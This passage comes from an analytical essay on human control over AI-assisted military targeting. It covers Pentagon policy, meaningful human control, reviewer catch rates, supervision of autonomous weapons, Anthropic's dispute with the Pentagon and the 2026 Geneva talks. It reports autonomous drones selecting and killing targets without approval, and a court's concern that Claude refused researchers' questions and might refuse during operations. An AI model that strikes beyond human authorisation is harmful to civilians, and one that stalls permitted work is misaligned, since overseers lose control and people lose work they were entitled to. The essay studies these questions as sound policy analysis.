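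Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, don't need the senior reviews, though they still need testing and a legal review. The same exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles, if they select equipment rather than people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from approval by three senior officials, so a weapon no longer needs that approval if its designer adds a person who selects each target. But the directive doesn't require anyone to measure how often that person refuses a wrong target. It treats the person's presence as a safeguard, which is consistent with the view that an accountable human decision is enough but isn't evidence for it.

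### Why it leaves out software that only recommends

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which excludes most decision-support software. It still covers some, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank those the operator has selected. For example, it covers a drone with built-in software that outlines vehicles for its pilot, but ordinarily not a separate program that proposes a building to headquarters staff, who later assign an aircraft to it. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, so a lawyer could still argue that software connected directly to a weapon is part of a weapon system.

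In the command-post example, software could do everything from detecting the aerials to ranking the building without coming under the directive. If a crew then dropped a laser-guided bomb, the directive would not cover the bomb either, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually. The law of war, the ordinary targeting procedure and the Pentagon's general principles for AI would still apply.

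CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that people still read the directive as a policy about drones and munitions, even though the software that commands them increasingly chooses what to strike. Bondar and Mande would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would still omit a program that recommends a target and waits for approval. But they also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, so it isn't clear whether they would include such a program.

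### A revision that is overdue

Hegseth signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that calls for an "AI-first" force. The Pentagon issued it as the Department of War (2026), a secondary name it adopted in 2025. In a passage quoted by the military communications association AFCEA, Hegseth wrote that staff must reinvent existing procedures as they would have designed them with today's AI, not just add AI to them. In targeting, that could mean adding an automated search for schools missing from the no-strike list, or dropping a second human review because it slows the process down.

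On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the update to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that troops depend on. The Pentagon was already in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had insisted on some limits on how its technology could be used.

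One passage of the memorandum makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but its obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. They don't mention how commanders choose targets, so the passage doesn't endorse this view. The memorandum also doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement, so the Pentagon could keep, tighten or drop it.

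The deadline passed without a published revision. In *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI summarised a Washington Post article and reported that none had appeared by the end of September. The 2023 text was still the latest public version in early December 2026. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, since it revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure.

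The Pentagon has moved ahead with other plans, including a new command to lead the use of unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a 30 November memo that sets dates for the command, which should begin operating by October 2027. None of the milestones she lists concerns the directive. Congress may impose its own requirements, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes final passage of the draft legislation as uncertain.

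According to RTVI's summary, American and Russian diplomats at the UN talks that ended on 4 September secured the removal of a draft provision that would have required a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that diplomats were also arguing over wording on human judgement and control, and that opponents of a binding treaty favoured flexibility. An official can, without contradiction, promise that people will check targets and oppose an international rule requiring it. But the promise gives outsiders less assurance than the rule would, because a government can change its own policy whenever it likes.

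### Whether anyone has looked at the target

Critics reply that a commander can be responsible for a strike even if nobody examined the target. Suppose a commander approves a list of 40 targets in an afternoon, and one listed as a command post is really a tax office. He is responsible for all 40, so investigators will know whom to question after the strike, but his responsibility doesn't protect the clerks in the building.

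Defenders can answer that every military staff depends on delegated trust. A commander relies on analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers instead of translating the intercepts, calculating the blast and visiting the town himself. Critics who expect him to check the software's work personally are asking for something commanders have never done with their human staff's work.

This answer works for the commander, but it doesn't show that anyone below him checked the target. In the example, the target developer had read the reports on the building and could refuse to move it forward. With a scored target, the commander may trust the validation board, the board may trust the folder, and the analyst who prepared the folder may trust the score. Each would then have relied on a colleague in the normal way, but nobody would have checked the building against independent evidence.

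That trust is also harder to justify without a track record. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. Because the sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, we can't tell from the survey how common the problem is. But if nobody monitors a system after it enters service, a commander has no good way to learn how often its recommendations are wrong.

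### What would have to be true

The view depends on how people work with the software, which officials can't establish by promising that a human decides. Staff must compare each proposed target with evidence the software did not select, even on the busiest days. The people who approve targets must also reject wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. If they don't, they are rubber-stamping, even if the rules clearly make them responsible.

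The argument from human error holds only if staff with the software make fewer mistakes than staff without it. For civilians to be safer overall, the improvement must also be large enough to outweigh any increase in the number of strikes. And for responsibility to make commanders careful, they must expect investigators to discover a wrongful strike and trace it to whoever approved it.

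## The view that approval counts only with time, evidence and power to refuse

Critics of the Pentagon's position agree that a named commander should answer for every strike. But they think the commander's approval protects nobody if the people who checked the target had no real chance of finding a mistake. In their view, a review counts only if the reviewer has enough time, can see the evidence behind the recommendation and is free to reject it. Many of them call this "meaningful human control".

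### From autonomous weapons to target lists

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* contrasted that promise with a 2011 document in which the Ministry of Defence said that an unmanned aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensor data could be "entirely legal". The group pointed out that people set at least a few limits on any weapon's mission, so a promise of human control, without further detail, rules out very little. It asked Britain to commit to meaningful control over each attack.

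Later that year the group wrote a memo for diplomats in Geneva, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). It warned that a person "in the loop" may only press a fire button every time a light comes on. It also discussed shells that search an area for the heat of a vehicle engine and strike the first match. The commander chooses the area and time but not the vehicle. He can still foresee what the shell might hit if the area is small, the time is short and he knows what else there gives off similar heat, such as a tractor or school bus.

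The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets "without human intervention", in a definition quoted by PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The Red Cross calls selecting and attacking targets the weapon's "critical functions". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined meaningful human control as control over these two functions.

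That definition suits weapons better than software that only recommends, because a person using such software still formally selects the target. *The 'Need' for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024), by two scholars of international law, examines decision-support systems and the harm to civilians from leaving them unregulated. The Red Cross was also taking up the subject, and Wolf cites a report on AI in decisions to use force that it published with the Geneva Academy in May 2024. By June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) covered how armies decide whom to target and how they weigh the expected harm to civilians, as well as the weapons themselves.

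The fullest statement of the scholars' view is a 2025 submission to the United Nations by Dorsey, Bo and colleagues. They argue that people worry too little about software errors because they assume human review will make up for them, when that review is "frequently superficial". The software's complexity and the faster pace of work affect how much reviewers can question. The software may also strengthen automation bias, anchoring (giving too much weight to the first answer seen) and a preference for acting over waiting. The submission is a position statement and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. After the school strike in Minab, Dorsey returned to the subject in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026).

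### Five conditions

The critics word their demands differently, but five conditions cover most of what they ask for.

The reviewer needs enough time to compare the recommendation with the evidence. Israeli reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on some targets in Gaza, which leaves little time for that comparison. Article 36 (2016) adds that information about a target goes out of date, so even a careful approval may no longer be justified a few days later if, for example, cars have stopped arriving at the supposed command post.

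She also needs access to the evidence. In its first paper on the term, Article 36 called for operators to know why somebody or something has suggested a particular object as a target. For the command post, she would need the reports on the aerials, the cars and the radio traffic, because a score of 92 alone gives her no reasons to assess. Ideally she would also have evidence beyond what the software selected, because a bad report that caused the software to err may mislead her too.

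The third condition is that she understands how the system fails. She needs to know that it tends to mistake tax offices with aerials for headquarters, or that it works badly in towns where several families share a phone, but she doesn't need to know the mathematics. The advocacy group Article 36 wants the people who use the technology in practice to be able to understand how it works, and commanders to know which kinds of object it will identify as targets.

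The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being punished. Article 36 bases its version of this condition on the legal duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack, and does not mention penalties. But an analyst who expects a bad performance review for slowing things down is unlikely to use her formal authority to refuse. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, claims that some targeting interfaces set high quotas and reward units with points that bring them more weapons. Hehir names no system and gives no source. If the claim is right, a refusal puts the reviewer's own unit at a disadvantage even when nobody reprimands her.

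Finally, there must be a record that others can examine, and it should cover what the reviewer saw, how long she had and what she rejected. Article 36 calls for accountability to extend beyond the commander to the people who supply the technology and the information. Investigators can hardly trace an error back to those people if the file contains only a signature.

These conditions apply to each attack. The organisation Article 36 worries that armies will gradually stretch the word "attack" until one legal judgement covers a whole operation. Staff could then spend hours reviewing a list of 40 targets, with lawyers present and full minutes taken, without anyone examining a particular building on the list.

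### When a review adds information

Validation is a procedure in which a reviewer who can refuse uses evidence to check that a target is what its proposers say it is and that forces may lawfully strike it. Rubber-stamping is a pattern of results in which the reviewer approves wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, so the catch rate equals the false rejection rate. A reviewer can sincerely follow the validation procedure and still rubber-stamp if the evidence she sees looks the same whether or not the target is real.

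A review improves the target list only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the correct ones. In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each check all of them. Both approve 95%, but the first rejects 50 at random, while the second rejects 40 wrong targets and 10 correct ones.

| | Random reviewer (on average) | Careful reviewer |
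|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong targets rejected | 2.5 | 40 |
| Correct targets rejected | 47.5 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 5% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | about 1% |
| Wrong targets still approved | 47.5 | 10 |

The random reviewer shortens the list but leaves the error rate at one target in 20. With the careful reviewer, about one approved target in 95 is wrong. Both approved 95% of the targets, so an official couldn't tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer had checked them carefully.

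For any reviewer, approval multiplies the odds that a target is wrong by

(1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − false rejection rate).

For the random reviewer, this ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so her approval is no evidence. For the careful reviewer, it is about 0.2, which cuts the odds of an error from 1 in 19 to 1 in 94. If a reviewer rejects correct entries at a higher rate than wrong ones, the ratio is above 1 and the approved list contains a larger share of errors than the original.

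A reviewer can do better than a rubber stamp and still miss most errors. If she catches 10% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct targets, she approves wrong targets about 0.95 times as often as correct ones. Her approval provides some information, but she still approves 45 of the 50 wrong targets. The reported check that the people on Lavender's list were men is similarly weak, since it would let through every male civilian on the list.

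### The September 2026 testimony

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, heard this argument on 16 September at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, told the commission that an approval button does not demonstrate human control, because the person pressing it may lack the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, addressed how these systems fail and whether anyone can audit them.

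Mysyshyn's testimony was about what pressing an approval button can prove, not how American reviewers actually perform. The two hypothetical reviewers support her point, since each presses the button 950 times. Her testimony therefore rebuts the claim that human approval is enough by itself, but it doesn't establish that the approvals behind any particular strikes were meaningless.

Some members of Congress had already tried to turn part of this view into law. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced in July. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Having a person press a button to approve a strike would probably satisfy that wording, but another clause would make commanders verify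 AI-generated targets using a source other than AI. The advocacy group ARI (2026) had asked Congress in June to ensure that the people involved have enough time and information to judge.

The clause on sources is the most useful part of the bill, though a better test than "non-AI" would be whether the second source contains the same errors as the first. If the software gets 50 targets wrong and an unrelated source repeats only one in ten of those errors, checking against it leaves five. If both draw on the same ten-year-old list of military buildings, checking may leave nearly all 50, even if a clerk typed the list by hand.

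### Whether anyone can measure the conditions

American officials prefer "appropriate" to "meaningful" partly because the right amount of involvement varies. Others call "meaningful" vague. Article 36 answers that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments define what those terms require. This is a fair reply to the Pentagon, but it leaves both sides without a standard. In 2016, Article 36 acknowledged that each element of control needs a test of what is sufficient, and offered its list of elements as a starting point for developing those tests. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposed using national weapons reviews to evaluate whether a system leaves room for meaningful control. Such reviews would at least raise the question before troops depend on the system.

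Some of the conditions are easy to record. Software can log how many minutes a reviewer spent and which reports she opened. An examination can test whether she knows the system's common mistakes, and personnel files may show what happened to people who refused. These records describe the circumstances of a review but don't measure its quality. An analyst may correctly recognise a school in five seconds, or study a misleading image for ten minutes and still approve the strike.

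The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects, measures the quality of review, but staff in a war can't easily calculate it because they don't know which recommendations are wrong. Investigating strikes afterwards provides only part of the missing information. Suppose a reviewer approves 950 of 1,000 recommended targets, and investigators later find that 10 of the 950 were wrong. She may have caught 40 of the software's 50 errors, or the software may have made only about ten errors and she may have rejected targets at random. To tell which, investigators would also have to find out how many of the 50 rejected targets were wrong, and armies have little reason to investigate targets they didn't strike. Experimenters avoid this problem by testing reviewers on cases with known answers.

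The catch rate also suits identification better than proportionality. Whether a building is a command post is a matter of fact, even if nobody on the staff knows the answer, but there is no correct answer against which to score a judgement that the expected deaths in the flats across the road are excessive. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too heavily on computer models can crowd out the judgement that proportionality requires, and may make civilian harm seem normal. A reviewer with an excellent catch rate for misidentified buildings could still defer far too readily to a number when judging proportionality.

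So the conditions are more useful for ruling out a bad review than for confirming a good one. We can doubt a review without an experiment if the reviewer had 20 seconds and saw only a score, but a reviewer with an hour and the full file might still miss the error. Even ruling out a bad review is hard for outsiders, because they rarely learn how much time reviewers had. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians. Lawmakers could reasonably start with the minutes spent per target and the number of refusals.

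### Whether the view holds software to a higher standard

Defenders of current practice can object that nobody set these conditions when analysts nominated targets. Commanders don't test their staff on how a particular analyst tends to go wrong, and a tired captain can't always explain why a building looks suspicious to him. People also make plenty of mistakes. According to The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, cited an analysis in 2021 in which misidentification accounted for about half of the examined civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan. The figure is third-hand and covers only the cases examined. It suggests that the old standard was not high, but it doesn't show that software would have done better.

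A stricter rule for software alone could do harm. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, note that proponents expect these systems to make operations more accurate and more lawful. Suppose they are right, and software gets 2% of targets wrong where analysts get 5% wrong. If only the software's nominations need a second source, staff in a hurry may turn to the analysts because their targets are approved faster. Moving 1,000 targets from software to analysts would then add 30 errors, plus any software errors the second source would have caught.

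There are still good reasons to worry more about software than about human analysts. A commander can ask an analyst what she saw and how sure she is. An analyst who misreads roof aerials may get a dozen folders wrong, while a program with the same fault can add every tax office in the country to the target list overnight. Reviewers may also find the hundredth such target more convincing because it resembles the 99 they have already approved.

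These reasons justify checking software's nominations more often, though, not exempting people's. The five conditions make just as much sense for a target that a colleague proposes in a one-line summary. It is also getting harder to tell whether a nomination came from a person or from software. The Western Journal reports that an intelligence report produced with the help of AI in spring 2026 falsely flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons, and that US forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project said it looked as though an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the report. A rule about "AI-generated targets" could easily miss a case like that, because the report would reach the commander as a person's work. A rule that covered every nomination would apply even if nobody disclosed that AI had been used.

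### Whether slower review could cost lives

Taking time to check a target could lead to more deaths than it prevents. If a launcher is about to fire rockets at a town, it may fire during a ten-minute check. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a real launcher fires during the check and kills ten people. Suppose also that 5% of launcher nominations are wrong, that the check catches 80% of the wrong ones, and that each wrong strike would kill ten civilians. On average, the delay then leads to 0.475 deaths per nomination and the check prevents 0.4, so checking does slightly more harm than good. If 10% of nominations are wrong, the delay leads to 0.45 deaths and the check prevents 0.8. These figures are invented, but they show that whether checking saves lives overall depends heavily on the error rate, which armies often don't know.

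Waiting ten more minutes to strike a command post that has stood in the same place for weeks would do almost no harm. The objection therefore applies mainly to dynamic targets and defence against incoming fire. Those who hold the view can accept this, as Article 36's own example of the heat-seeking shell suggests. When there is no time to examine each target, people can exercise judgement beforehand by limiting where and for how long a system operates and what it may strike. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* points out that automated air defences already work within narrow limits that people set in advance.

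The same essay argues that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight if they also want targeting at machine speed. It proposes that they redesign oversight instead of giving it up, by agreeing now which judgements must stay human and by using AI to improve the checking as well as the targeting. This seems right when the enemy sets the pace but less convincing when the army does, since a headquarters that can't properly review 1,000 planned targets in a day could choose to strike 300.

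Hehir raises a harder problem, the volume of strikes, which better review wouldn't solve. The law weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time. A thousand strikes in a day might each lawfully kill ten civilians, for a total of 10,000. A reviewer who met all five conditions and caught every misidentified building would have no reason to refuse any of these strikes.

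## The view that approval of each strike can give way to supervision

Some defence officials expect armed forces to stop requiring a person to approve every strike. People would decide beforehand what a system may attack, where and for how long. They would then watch it work and intervene if something went wrong, a role known as being "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

Replacing approval with supervision matters most when the reviewer does not act. If a strike on the supposed command post needs her approval and she is busy, it does not happen, but if she only supervises, it goes ahead unless she stops it.

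Two independent arguments support this view. One is that approving each strike takes too long. The other is that people have always controlled force largely through planning, testing and rules, so they could keep control without the final approval.

### When approval takes too long

In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said someone would always be accountable for the military's technology. But he doubted that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision, saying "I don't think that's possible anymore" (The Washington Times, 2024).

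The Pentagon has since added a similar expectation to its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April 2026 and has not released. Bloomberg reviewed the document and found a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter says that a human currently initiates actions, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

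These passages are forecasts, so they don't allow a unit to skip an approval today. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI has shaped, but Bloomberg notes that the doctrine doesn't supply them.

Speed is a good reason to drop approval of each strike when a missile will arrive in seconds, but lost communications can be an even better one. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to their operators. Without that link, an operator can't approve a strike however quickly they think, so a force that insists on approval must accept that the drone will fail.

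The argument is weaker when the link works and the targets can wait. Suppose software starts an attack every 86 seconds, the average pace on the first day of the Iran war, and a supervisor needs five minutes to check a target properly. She can examine about 29% of the targets, and the other attacks go ahead unexamined. If she catches 80% of the errors among the targets she examines, she catches about 23% of all errors. Four supervisors could examine every target if each attack left them five minutes. But an army with that much staff and time could have the same four people approve each target and lose almost nothing. In this case, supervision saves time only if people leave some attacks unchecked or check them less thoroughly.

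### When control lies in many places

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof looked at how people exercise control in ordinary air operations. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the building. Other people have identified it, worked out its coordinates, estimated the civilian harm and advised on the law. If control meant only what the pilot knows and decides at the moment of release, a good deal of conventional bombing would lack it. Ekelhof concluded that control is distributed among many people, who exercise it at different stages of the process.

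For a system that attacks without approval, those stages would include testing it before use, restricting the kinds of object it may attack, limiting where and for how long it may operate, and setting rules on when to switch it on. Supporters of supervision can argue that if an army does all this well, a final approval of each strike adds little.

Ekelhof's account doesn't by itself establish that supervision can replace approval of each strike. People can exercise control at several stages and still need every one of them. Suppose four stages each catch half of the wrong targets that reach them. If each stage uses independent evidence, one wrong target in 16 gets through, and removing the last stage raises that to one in eight. If all four stages rely on the same folder and miss the same things, half the wrong targets get through with or without the last stage. So the value of the final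 approval depends on whether the person giving it knows anything the others didn't. In the command-post example, the crew would know something new if they saw children walk into the yard after the planners had finished.

### Tracking and tracing

If control can be distributed, people need a way to distinguish it from having no control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two requirements to systems made up of people, machines and procedures.

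They call the first condition tracking. A system meets it if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. In the command post example, the commander wants to attack the building because officers direct artillery from it, and he would not want to attack it if they had left and a clinic had moved in. To apply the condition, we ask what the whole system, staff included, would do if the facts changed in that way. If the attack would go ahead because the software registers only aerials and radio traffic, the system isn't tracking his reasons, even if the officers are still there today and the strike happens to hit the right people.

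The other condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person among those who designed or used it. This person must know what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer may know that the software confuses tax offices with headquarters but not know that an army is using it in a town. The commander there may accept full responsibility without knowing about the fault. Neither meets the condition, because the same person must have both kinds of understanding.

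Neither condition requires final approval of each strike. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles might meet both without it, and a headquarters where someone approves every recommendation might still fail both. This is probably the best theoretical support for the supervision view, but it sets a demanding standard, because commanders have many reasons to hold fire besides mistaken identity.

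War on the Rocks gives an example based on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether they should. An enemy commander may be a lawful target but also taking part in secret ceasefire talks that a strike would almost certainly end. Software that has no information about the talks can't take them into account. Staff could remove him from the target list in advance, but only if they had thought of it and the people running the system knew about the talks.

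Tracking is also hard to test, because it concerns what a system would do in situations that haven't arisen. Engineers can test the software on pictures of clinics and schools with aerials, but they can't test it on every building it might encounter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account identifies what engineers should look for, but not how reliably a system must respond before an army can trust it.

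### The precedent of air defence

Armed forces have supervised automatic weapons for decades. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes air defences that identify and respond to incoming missiles and aircraft faster than an operator could. It cites an estimate that 89 countries use such defences. Britain's include Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range.

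These systems work in an unusually favourable setting. Radar can measure a missile's speed, height and course, which are nearly enough to identify it because few civilian objects fly at a warship in that way. The crew can switch the gun on when they expect an attack and off when friendly aircraft are near. The gun covers only a small area around the ship, and the crew may die if it doesn't fire. Even so, operators of automated air defences have made fatal mistakes, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

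An office becomes a military objective through its use, which radar can't measure. A town also has far more civilian buildings than a ship has civilian aircraft nearby. If software mislabels one civilian object in 1,000, a ship that passes ten civilian aircraft a day can expect one mistake every 100 days. A system with the same error rate that scans 20,000 civilian buildings would wrongly list about 20 of them on its first pass. The area and time limits that make the ship's gun tolerable would help much less in a town, because even a small part of it holds hundreds of buildings.

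Supervision is harder still when the targets are people. POST reports that Israel uses fixed uncrewed guns for border defence and that South Korea has tried them. These guns can aim and fire automatically at anyone who approaches. A commander can limit such a gun to a strip of land, but a soldier, a farmer and someone trying to surrender may all cross the strip at the same walking pace.

According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. A single case can't show whether fully autonomous drones kill civilians more often than piloted drones do.

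Armies may not need new weapons to replace approval of each strike with supervision. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in service. With these weapons, a commander could make the switch by changing an order.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to part of this before the doctrine changed. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement quoted by Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company argued that current models were not "reliable enough" for such weapons and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic also wanted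 humans to make the final decision to use force.

The concern about reliability applies to today's models, and better ones might resolve it. But requiring a human to make the final decision would still prevent a system from deciding alone, even if it made fewer mistakes than people, unless Anthropic also regards that requirement as temporary.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't restrict what the military may lawfully do. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That would be much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic described.

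On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a California court struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

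Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. The judges found that fear reasonable, partly because the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited.

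On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support of the request and warned that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the judges to agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

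The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, so the case doesn't settle whether a model can safely choose targets. Both sides argued that the model might be unreliable. Anthropic worried that it would attack when it shouldn't, and the Pentagon worried that it would stop working when troops needed it. Someone supervising an autonomous system would have to deal with both kinds of failure.

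### The Red Cross case for binding limits

The Red Cross objects to the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. A person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains. But the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions require people to make judgements about attacks, and someone who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

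The Red Cross therefore wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In its 2021 position, it suggested confining the permitted weapons to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians, limiting the area, duration and scale of their use, and requiring supervisors who have time to intervene. A ship's gun that fires at missiles could meet these limits, but a strike on the command post couldn't, because the post is an ordinary building. So the Red Cross accepts supervision, but only in settings that resemble air defence.

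The law of armed conflict already applies to these weapons, as governments that oppose a treaty can point out, but each army decides for itself how much predictability the law requires. A government that sees a rival loosening its limits has an obvious reason to loosen its own. A treaty would give less protection than promised if the countries most likely to use the weapons stayed out.

### What states agreed in Geneva

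States discussed the question from 16 to 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. A group of government experts had drafted elements of a possible agreement. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context, partly through limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration. By September 2026 the draft reportedly no longer required a person to check AI-selected targets.

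According to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, the experts reached consensus among 128 states on a text that included a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which the states did not publish at first. They left open whether the eventual agreement would be binding.

Campaigners wanted the conference to order treaty negotiations with a one-year deadline, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty at the conference. But decisions under the convention require consensus. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international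 'killer robots' pact*, and the Ukrainian site LB.ua, relaying the Guardian, reports that Russia also dragged out the talks.

Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The experts will work on an agreement in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to binding rules was "still open". The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

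Any agreement would probably not cover most software that recommends a target and waits for approval, but it could cover the same software if a person only supervised it. Like the Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, this would give governments a reason to keep a person approving each strike, whether or not that person checked anything.

### Whether Britain will let AI choose targets

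In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. Al Carns, the armed forces minister at the time, told the newspaper that forces must be able to take people out of the process when necessary, because adversaries would not observe the same limits. The Greek site in.gr reports that he had exceptional cases in mind and said the idea was consistent with existing policy.

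He may have been right about the policy. The Ministry of Defence says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. But its requirement for weapons that identify, select and attack targets is "context-appropriate human involvement", and a minister could argue that setting limits beforehand meets it. Another British statement, reproduced by The Cove, describes such involvement as the way to achieve "meaningful human control", so Britain has adopted the campaigners' phrase without accepting their conditions.

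Britain has since changed prime minister but has kept the wording. After the Geneva conference, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain had joined the consensus there and would retain context-appropriate human involvement, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The reports show that officials considered the change and that a minister wanted the option, but not that Britain has decided to let AI choose targets. It could probably do so in some cases without rewriting its policy.

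### The facts on which the three views depend

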